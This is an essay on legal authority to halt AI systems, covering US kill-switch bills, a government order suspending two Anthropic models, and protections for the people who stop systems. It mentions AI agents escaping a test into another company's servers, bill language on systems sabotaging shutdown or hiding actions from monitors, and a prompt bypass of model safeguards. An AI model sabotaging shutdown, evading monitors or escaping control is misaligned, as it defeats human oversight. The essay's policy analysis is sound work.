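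An infrastructure operator can often act faster than a court, but being able to block something doesn't mean it has the right to. Perez describes how LinkedIn blocked hiQ, which was collecting data from its site. HiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and LinkedIn prevailed only after more than five years, based on its contract terms. A cloud company that cut off the benefits program would probably also have to rely on its contract. If the contract didn't allow the halt, the company might have to compensate the provider, even if the halt had protected thousands of claimants.

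### The bills before Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order halts. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. The bill would not cover a small firm that sells benefits software, but it might cover the maker of a large model inside that software.

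A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

Under the bill, the department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents would include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. They would also include a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, even if no one had been hurt. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power more narrowly, as one for cases in which a deployed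 model causes catastrophic harm.

An incident also includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover an assistant that flatters its users to keep them talking. The main safeguard against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. To count under the bill, an incident must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Even if a test is arguably no longer structured once the agents have escaped into another company's servers, an unreleased model might still fall outside the bill, because the criteria for coverage concern technology that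 a company already sells. That is a serious gap if the most capable systems are dangerous before they go on sale.

The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify its compliance.

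The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. It could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Orders of this kind would probably face constitutional objections.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations. The higher fine would use up a year's revenue in 25 days for a company that earned $500 million a year from a model. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The fine alone might not stop it, but the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

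Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced models to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This would ensure that a means of stopping exists, but it would do little if the company prefers to carry on. Kennedy tried to pass the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection has less force against the House bill, whose thresholds exclude most such products.

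The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could apply to an unreleased model, but "imminent" and "catastrophic" both set a high bar, and officials would have to predict harm rather than point to an event that had already happened.

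| Bill | Who decides on a halt | Trigger | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Left to the company | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, with changes under discussion |

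None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to advance. In November, Lieu said that Congress could still pass his bill before its term ended. Any bill that does not pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

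The state AI laws that Perez examined impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and give no one the power to interrupt a running system. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form the party's work on AI will take and think the states may move faster.

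### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

The count is only a rough guide to how well the law protects people. It weights a company's internal policy the same as a regulation that binds 27 countries, and it omits general powers such as the FTC's because the survey covers only AI instruments. But none of the 40 instruments gives an overseer a complete answer about whether she can halt a system.

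Perez's study of AI incidents found no stop in about 80% of them. It drew on the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Perez used 80 of the database's 1,480 incidents to develop his questions and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex code the rest separately. He then excluded those in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

For each incident, the models recorded whether a technical cutoff, a private decision, an infrastructure company, a court or a government agency had stopped the system, or whether it had not stopped. The 80% figure probably understates how often people stop harmful systems, because a fault that an engineer catches in five minutes is unlikely to reach a public database. Less visible harms that nobody stops may also go unreported, so the true figure is hard to guess.

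The models also classified whether a stop had been feasible and, if not, whether technical means or legal authority was missing. Overall, legal authority was missing more often, as with deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, but for physical harms and autonomous systems, technical means were missing more often.

This result depends on what counts as a means of stopping a system. Somebody can nearly always disconnect a program that runs on a server, whereas a car on a motorway needs equipment to stop it safely. If disconnection is enough, most failures to stop ordinary software will count as legal almost by definition.

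The two models agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents, compared with 80% on what had stopped the system. Cohen's kappa for feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. He fixed his rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole set, but after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. The finding about what was missing is therefore plausible, but much less secure than the finding that most systems did not stop.

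Perez also found that stops became more common as systems became more autonomous. This is compatible with the finding that autonomous systems lacked a means of stopping, which covers only incidents in which nobody stopped them. He counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and agentic incidents were rare in the database, so the results may not carry over to software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

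If the broad pattern is right, the EU's stop requirement is poorly suited to the benefits program. It will provide a way to stop the program, but the officer lacks the authority to use it. A requirement to build a stop is more useful for an AI agent that runs across several companies' systems, because the authority to halt the agent is of little use to someone who can't reach every part of it.

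## Halting without having to give a reason

If the law let the benefits officer halt the program, it would also have to specify what she must know or show first. Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that American lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it dangerously unclear when anyone should use one. A law can require proof of a defined danger, a reasonable belief in danger, or no reason at all.

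### Proof of a defined danger

Requiring proof of danger is the strictest condition for a halt. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in autumn 2026 that would let a federal judge in Washington suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge for an order.

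A trigger like this protects companies from rash orders, but it can exclude serious incidents. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the thresholds. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics that the thresholds come from California law, but he accepted that they must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

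Requiring proof before a halt can allow errors that the halt would have prevented. In the earlier example of the benefits program, a one-day halt prevents 80 errors if the program is faulty and adds 15 if it is not.

| Chance that the program is faulty | Errors a one-day halt prevents, on average |
|---|---|
| 5% | −10 |
| 16% | 0 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 95% | 75 |

If proof means being 95% sure, the officer must leave the program running when the chance of a fault is 50%, even though halting it would prevent about 33 errors a day.

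### A reasonable belief in danger

The union CWA's *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* recounts that in 1974 two workers at a Whirlpool plant refused to crawl out on a screen from which a co-worker had fallen to his death. Federal workplace safety law did not mention a right to refuse dangerous work, but the Secretary of Labor had issued a regulation that protected it. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). It protects a worker who reasonably fears death or serious injury and reasonably believes that no less drastic alternative is available. *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) says the Secretary could find an implied right to refuse because Congress had meant to prevent injuries. It adds that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work.

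The two workers did not have to prove that the screen would give way. A fear can be reasonable even if the worst is unlikely, so this trigger can allow action well before anyone has proof. It would still be little use to the benefits officer, because a wrongful refusal of benefits does not usually threaten death or serious injury. It also covers only the worker's own task, so the Whirlpool workers had a privilege to stay off the screen but no power to shut down the plant.

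California's safety regulation for oil refineries, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, allows every employee, including those of contractors, to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Every employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partly or completely shut down a process because of a process safety hazard. But only the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown. The provision does not specify how sure the operator must be that the hazard exists.

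This is a practical answer to a problem Perez describes: the people who know something is wrong may not be the people who should have the authority to stop it. A maintenance worker may be the first to smell a leak, but abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so it makes sense for a trained operator to decide. At the benefits agency, caseworkers and the staff who hear appeals could likewise recommend a halt, and the officer could order one.

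The refinery employer must document the shutdowns and the recommendations. If the operator rejects a recommendation and the unit later catches fire, investigators can find out who warned her and when. Without such a record, missed halts are harder to count than needless ones. The employer must also let workers report hazards anonymously and answer written reports within 30 days. That is too slow for an emergency, but anonymity may bring in warnings from people who are afraid to give their names.

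California has proposed amending the regulation in response to a lawsuit by an oil industry association, according to the Department of Industrial Relations' *Notice of Public Hearing*. The regulation's division between refusing, recommending and ordering also appears in a California Legislature analysis of a bill called SB 966.

### No reason at all

Article 28 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) lets a participant withdraw from a trial at any time, without detriment and without having to justify it. The researchers may keep using data collected with her consent before she withdrew. Article 9 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) gives a person who buys something at a distance, such as online or by telephone, 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. She may have to pay to return the goods, and the directive excludes some purchases, such as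 goods made to her specifications.

Neither the participant nor the consumer needs to consider many people who had no part in the arrangement. The participant is stopping something that other people are doing to her body, and if she had to justify leaving, the researchers could try to argue her out of it. The consumer is leaving her own bargain, which she made without seeing the goods. The trader chose to sell that way and can build the cost of returns into its prices.

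Under Article 38 of the Clinical Trials Regulation, however, a sponsor that halts a whole trial because the balance of benefits and risks has changed must notify the national authorities within 15 days and give its reasons. It may stop the trial before explaining why, but it must explain because its decision affects every participant.

There are exceptions to this pattern. The Whirlpool workers were protecting their own bodies and still needed a reason, probably because they were refusing part of a job that they meant to keep. And some people can exercise power over others without explaining themselves. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button without first asking permission or giving a reason, even though this stops every rider, but the button is meant for emergencies, not for fun. Lawyers in American trials may reject a limited number of potential jurors without a reason, but since *Batson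 v. Kentucky* in 1986, a prosecutor has had to explain rejections that appear to be based on race, because unexplained rejections could hide discrimination.

The trial participant's right therefore doesn't automatically extend to the officer. A claimant who took her own claim out of the program and asked for a caseworker would be in a similar position to the participant, but the officer's halt affects 500 claimants a day, none of whom agreed to it. Letting the officer halt without giving a reason can be justified only if claimants do better that way.

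### What it costs to demand a reason

One problem with requiring a reason is that it delays the halt. If the officer has to write a justification and wait half a day for a manager to accept it, a faulty program makes about 40 more errors than caseworkers would have made in that time. An AI agent could do far more damage in half a day.

After reading refusals for years, the officer may also notice that today's look odd before she can say what is wrong. A rule that excludes such hunches discards some of her best evidence. However, hunches can be wrong, and the experiments on overrides give little reason to trust people's judgment of single decisions. A hunch is safer as a reason to halt than as a reason to override a decision, because a 16% chance of a fault is enough to justify halting.

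Opaque systems make a halt even harder to explain. The officer cannot find the faulty line of code, and an engineer may not be able to either. This is a good argument against requiring a diagnosis, but a weaker one against requiring any reason at all. "It has refused every claim since nine o'clock" is an excellent reason to halt, and the officer can give it without knowing the cause. With AI agents, even the symptoms may be misleading. Perez warns that an agent can corrupt the evidence on which a decision to stop it depends, so a law that required clear evidence would work worst against the agents best at hiding it.

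Perhaps the strongest argument for not requiring a reason is that people who expect to be second-guessed will wait too long to halt. If the officer halts the program whenever the chance of a fault reaches 16%, about five in six of the halts she makes right at that threshold will prove needless and look like mistakes, even though she was right to make them. If having to defend a needless one-day halt bothers her as much as 65 wrong decisions would, she will wait until the chance of a fault reaches 50%.

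### What silence can hide

An officer who never has to explain herself could halt the program to gain leverage in a pay dispute. Her manager could press her to halt it just before the agency runs out of money for the month. If nobody records anything, these halts look the same as a halt prompted by a real fault.

Needless halts also harm people who depend on the service, most of all when no caseworkers are available to take over. Not having to give a reason helps an officer who would otherwise be too reluctant to halt the system, but it removes a check on one who is too eager to do so.

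The agency also learns less when the officer halts the program without giving a reason. Suppose she halts it after noticing that it keeps refusing people who are paid weekly. If she tells the engineers, they can start with the code that reads payslips. If they take three more days to find the fault because she says nothing, the caseworkers will make about 45 more errors than the repaired program would have made. And unless the agency knows what she saw, it will never find out whether she tends to halt too soon or too late.

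### Stop first, record afterwards

The arguments for and against requiring a reason mostly apply at different times. Having to give a reason before a halt could delay the officer, who may also be too uncertain to explain what is wrong. Learning from the halt and detecting abuse require information only afterwards. So the officer should be able to halt the program without first giving anyone a reason, as long as somebody makes a factual record soon after.

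The record should cover what she saw and did, without requiring her to show that she was right. The program's logs can supply the time, the software version and the recent decisions. She can add a few sentences, and "I can't say what is wrong, but these refusals don't look like last week's" should be acceptable. If writing the entry bothers her as much as five wrong decisions would, her threshold for halting rises only from 16% to about 21%. The refinery regulation is a useful model because it makes documentation the employer's duty, so an incomplete form is not the operator's offence.

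One objection is that people invent better reasons once they know how things turned out. The officer should therefore write her account before the engineers report what they found. A dishonest officer could also make up a symptom. The logs will sometimes contradict her, but a single record may well not be enough to expose her, and a series of records is more informative. Even an officer with perfect judgment could find that five of her six halts were needless, but twelve needless halts that all began on Friday afternoons would need an explanation. Officers will keep honest records only if the agency cannot dismiss them for candid entries.

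The compromise suits a benefits program because a halt there does limited harm and the agency can reverse it. Where stopping is dangerous, as at a refinery, the law should let fewer people act first.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government disclosed very little about its reasons for the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

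Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials on 11 June that the company's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also mentions reported fears of unauthorised Chinese access.

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that Friday in which the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and would not give details.

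The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its ban on foreign nationals covered those inside the United States as well, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

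The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products could lose service even if all their staff were American. Those companies had even less chance than Anthropic to learn the reason.

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Officials verbally described one bypass to the company, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and concluded that the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a product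 that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that the same standard would stop almost all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every bypass.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but thezvi also concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no real bypass. He still argued that the government needs the power to take such a model offline for a good reason and deserves some deference in an emergency.

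Unnamed officials gave other explanations in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. This is worrying if it influenced the decision, because being disrespectful to officials does not make a company's model more dangerous. But Anthropic's response may equally have given officials good reason to doubt that it would fix a real problem, and outsiders cannot tell which is true without a published reason.

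The possible reasons also call for different remedies. If the danger was a way around the safeguards, Anthropic could fix them. If it was Chinese access, better identity checks might have been enough. A ban on foreign nationals makes more sense as a response to fears about foreign access than to a bypass, which an American could use just as easily. If the government had been required to state the danger in writing, somebody could have asked whether the order suited it.

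On 26 June, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that both models were back the next day. The company had worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic still maintained that the technique revealed no cyber capability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work.

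The new safeguard also blocked some harmless requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some ordinary coding and debugging tasks would temporarily go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to models before release, share information about bypasses and misuse, and put resources into joint safety research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

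Those commitments may well be worth having, but they go far beyond one bypass. A government that never has to say why it stopped a system can keep it stopped until the company agrees to something else. The partial reopening raised a similar concern because officials decided which organisations could use the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

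### Why a state should explain itself sooner

Most of the arguments for excusing the officer from giving a reason do not apply to a government. She may have only a hunch, whereas officials had heard about Amazon's research the day before they issued the order. She may fear her employer, but the Commerce Department has no such reason to fear Anthropic. She also stops her own agency's program, while the government stopped someone else's service, which people around the world were using.

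A government may have good grounds for keeping its reasons for a halt secret. Publishing a working bypass would teach it to attackers, and publishing intelligence about foreign access might reveal its source. But officials can give the company the details in confidence and publish a general description of the danger. The need for secrecy therefore justifies limiting who sees the reasons, not withholding them from everyone.

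A state has a stronger case for not giving a reason when it stops using a system itself than when it orders others to stop. If the welfare agency stops buying the benefits program, it is acting as a customer, and many government contracts let it end the purchase for convenience. If the state orders everyone else to stop using the program, it should state its legal basis and the danger at once and give the company the evidence within days.

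Cimino and Thezvi disagree about whether a government may halt a model before a judge agrees. Cimino wants a court to decide quickly, as it can with urgent workplace dangers, because the power to halt a model is open to abuse. Thezvi replies that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the model should come down first and the company should be able to challenge the order quickly afterwards. He also notes that American workplace safety law already lets a judge issue a temporary order without notice to the employer. The calculation for the benefits program supports him on timing, since waiting for proof can do more harm than acting early when a missed halt is much more harmful than a needless one, but it does not support issuing an order without an explanation.

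Giving a reason can also make a halt narrower. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote to California's governor to oppose requirements for switches that shut down entire models, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company prefers to disable a single problematic agent or cut off a particular customer. This would spare most users, but a company can do it only if whoever orders the halt tells it which agent or customer is causing the problem.

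## Protecting the person who halts from penalty

The officer who halts the benefits program without first giving a reason may still be punished for it later. Her manager could dismiss her, give her a poor appraisal or hold her to a monthly target that the halt has made impossible to meet. If she leaves a faulty program running, she may get the blame for that instead. A law can prevent some of these penalties, but it does little to help people who fail to stop a system for reasons other than fear.

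### Which penalties a law can reach

Dismissal, demotion and formal discipline are the easiest penalties to forbid, because someone imposes them on a known date and often has to record the reason. A court can examine the decision and reverse it. A law can also protect pay, but only if it does so expressly. Employers did not have to pay workers like those at Whirlpool for the time they refused to work, so a person can lose wages by exercising a right to stop.

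Poor performance ratings are harder to deal with. A manager who resents a halt can mark the officer down for "judgment", and the officer may not realize that the rating mattered until a colleague gets the promotion she wanted. A law can forbid this, but the officer will struggle to prove that the halt was the reason for the low rating.

The person who halts an AI system can be penalized because of a performance target, even if nobody decides to punish her. Suppose the agency pays its staff a bonus for deciding 10,000 claims in a month. It has kept ten of its 40 caseworkers, who can decide about 125 claims a day without the system, so a two-day halt leaves 750 claims undecided and everyone in the office loses the bonus. A ban on retaliation doesn't help, since nobody has retaliated. The agency would have to leave halted days out of the target.

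In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), some gig workers similarly said that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work. These workers weren't overseeing a system. Their accounts don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that people will take risks to protect a rating even when no manager has threatened them.

Civil liability is different because the claim may come from outside the agency. A tenant who falls behind on her rent during a halt might sue the officer, and so might the company that supplies the program. A law that restrains only the employer would not stop either of them. To protect the officer, the legislature would have to bar these claims or direct them to the agency.

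### The Platform Work Directive

The closest existing AI rule is Article 10(2) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. These companies must employ enough people to oversee how automated decisions affect their workers. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions". They "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions.

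"Other adverse treatment" is a broad phrase that could well include a poor rating, though probably not a target the company set for everyone in advance. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, describes the overseer's authority as a right to override.

However, Article 10(2) does not mention halting a system. If the overseers find a high risk of discrimination, or find that a decision has infringed a worker's rights, Article 10(3) requires the company to take the necessary steps, which may include ceasing to use the system. The company therefore decides whether to halt. An overseer who switched the system off herself could argue that the word "including" in Article 10(2) leaves room for powers other than overriding decisions. Her employer could reply that she had gone beyond her functions and lost her protection.

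She may also have trouble proving why she lost her job. Suppose she reverses a pay cut that the software imposed on 40 couriers, and three months later the company dismisses her for poor communication. Article 23 would help a courier in this position. He could demand written grounds for the dismissal, and if he established facts that suggested retaliation, the company would generally have to prove that it had another reason. But Article 23 protects "persons performing platform work", which an overseer at head office doesn't do. The directive's provisions on compensation and adverse treatment have the same limit.

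Unless national law is more generous, she must therefore prove the motive herself. Article 21 helps her somewhat by letting courts order the company to disclose evidence in cases about the directive. Article 24 also allows fines for companies that breach Article 10, which might deter her employer but wouldn't get her job back. These fines can reach the higher limit in EU data protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

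None of this helps the benefits officer, because a welfare agency is not a labour platform. Many overseers who do work for platforms do not yet benefit either. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported for EUobserver that all but four had missed the deadline. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same findings. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law.

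In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. These counts cover the directive as a whole, so they don't show how well the four states that met the deadline protect overseers. In the other states, an overseer generally can't sue a private company for breaching a directive that her government has not implemented, although she may have a claim against the government. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive due in 2021.

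### Stop-work authority and the data protection officer

The US regulation 30 CFR 250.1930 protects offshore oil and gas workers who halt work. It requires each operator's procedures to give all personnel the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent danger, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, so a cook who sees a frayed cable should be able to stop a crane.

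This rule is weak if the operator punishes the cook anyway. The regulator can cite the operator for noncompliance, impose civil penalties or begin proceedings to disqualify it from operating, but none of these sanctions pays the cook his lost wages. The rule also does not settle who must prove why he lost his job. He would have to seek a remedy under some other law.

Data protection officers, by contrast, have strong protection but little power. Many organisations in the EU must appoint one to advise on data protection law and monitor compliance. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation may not instruct the officer how to perform these tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She also reports directly to the highest level of management, but she cannot order anyone to stop using a system. If her employer breaches Article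 38(3), a regulator can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, while her remedy depends on national law.

German law provides a strong form of that remedy. An employer that is legally required to have a data protection officer can dismiss her only for a serious cause, such as grave misconduct, even if the dismissal is unrelated to her tasks. Otherwise the dismissal is void. In *Leistritz*, a 2022 case about an officer whose company had outsourced her work, the Court of Justice held that EU law permits this stricter rule. In Hohfeld's terms, a protected officer has an immunity rather than a claim. She doesn't need to prove the employer's motive because, without a serious cause, the employer has no power to dismiss her.

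The Court also said that national protection may not prevent an employer from dismissing an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or doesn't perform her tasks properly. The same exception would make sense for the benefits officer, as long as a needless halt doesn't by itself count as evidence of incompetence.

### American bills for health workers

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress, would give health workers more detailed protection than any of these rules. It would cover licensed professionals, including those who decide whether an insurer pays for treatment. Their employers would have to let them override an AI system's output when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, and could not punish them for doing so.

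The punishments the bill forbids include dismissal, retaliatory investigations, worse shifts, missed promotions, poor performance reviews, and any other action or inaction that leaves the professional materially worse off. That might cover a bonus scheme that penalised overrides, but the employer could respond that it set the same target for everyone.

Employers would also have to ban sharing data on how often a particular professional overrides the system, which would make it harder for managers to pressure a doctor whose override rate looks too high. But the examples of bail judges and radiologists discussed earlier showed that good reviewers are already hard to identify, and it would be even harder for a hospital that could not share individual records. Letting an independent body hold the data, without allowing managers to consult it about individuals, might be better than banning sharing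 altogether.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. A nurse would have to show that her override contributed to her employer's decision to punish her. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the override. This is much easier for her than proving that the override was the main reason, since employers rarely state their motives.

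She could also sue, and a court could award her up to three times her losses and temporarily reinstate her while the case continued. If losing her job costs her $40,000 and she has a one-in-three chance of winning, simple compensation leaves her about $27,000 worse off on average, while triple damages let her break even. She would still need to pay rent during the lawsuit, and temporary reinstatement would give her a wage to do so.

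| Rule | Whom it protects | For what act | Who must prove the motive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | Overseers of a labour platform's automated decisions | Exercising their functions, including overriding decisions | Not settled for overseers | Mostly national law, plus fines on the platform |
| Offshore rule, 30 CFR 250.1930 | All personnel | Stopping work or declining a task in imminent danger | Not settled | Sanctions against the operator |
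| GDPR, Article 38(3) | Data protection officers | Performing their tasks | National law | National law, plus fines on the organisation |
| Right to Override Act (not law) | Health professionals | Making a decision contrary to an AI output | In Labor Department complaints, the employer, once the worker shows that the override contributed | Damages, reinstatement and civil penalties |

Under the bill, a nurse could override a faulty system's advice about her own patients, but she could not switch the system off for the whole hospital. She could also report a pattern of faulty advice to a committee, at least half of whose members would not be managers. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

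California came closer to enacting such a law. Its bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against health workers who overrode AI, and would have let those workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports, although he praised its aims.

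He signed AB 1979 instead. From January 2027, clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgment when they use AI. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes enforcement by the boards that license health professionals. A board's power to discipline doctors does little to help one whose hospital has dismissed her for following the rules.

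### When nobody is afraid and nobody stops

Even if airlines never punished a pilot for a go-around, the share of unstable approaches that end in one might not rise much above the 3% mentioned earlier. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so a pilot who has continued many of them may believe that the next will be fine. A go-around also takes time and fuel, and it carries risks. So the low rate alone doesn't show how much of pilots' reluctance comes from fear of their employer.

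Fear of an employer cannot explain why riders on the Boston-area escalator in February 2026 did not press the stop button, because they had no job to lose by pressing it. Perez adds that two people pulled at the trapped man, Steven McCluskey, before moving on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Some riders were therefore willing to help, but none thought of the button or felt able to use it. This was also unusual. In a study of surveillance footage that Perez cites, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

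The benefits officer may hesitate for similar reasons. She may not recognise the fault, may assume that the engineers have noticed it, or may be unsure what the stop procedure will do because she has never used it. A ban on dismissal does not address these problems. The offshore rule does more to address them than the others because it requires operators to train new workers in stop-work authority, review it at every safety meeting and include it in the written hazard analysis for each job. An agency could easily do something similar by having its officers practise a halt every few months.

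Making the first step smaller can also help. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. The worker doesn't have to decide alone to stop a whole factory, and asking for help becomes a normal part of the job. But the cord is only one part of how Toyota runs its factories, so we can't judge from the company's reputation for quality how much the cord contributes.

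A benefits agency could use the same arrangement, with a button that calls an engineer and halts the program after 30 minutes unless the officer cancels the halt. At 500 decisions in an eight-hour day, the program would decide about 31 claims in that time. That seems acceptable in return for a second opinion, but a 30-minute delay would be far too long for an AI agent that can delete records in seconds.

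### Blame for failing to halt

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, while an overseer who takes the blame protects the company and the technology.

In an often-cited example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver, who had been streaming a television show, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

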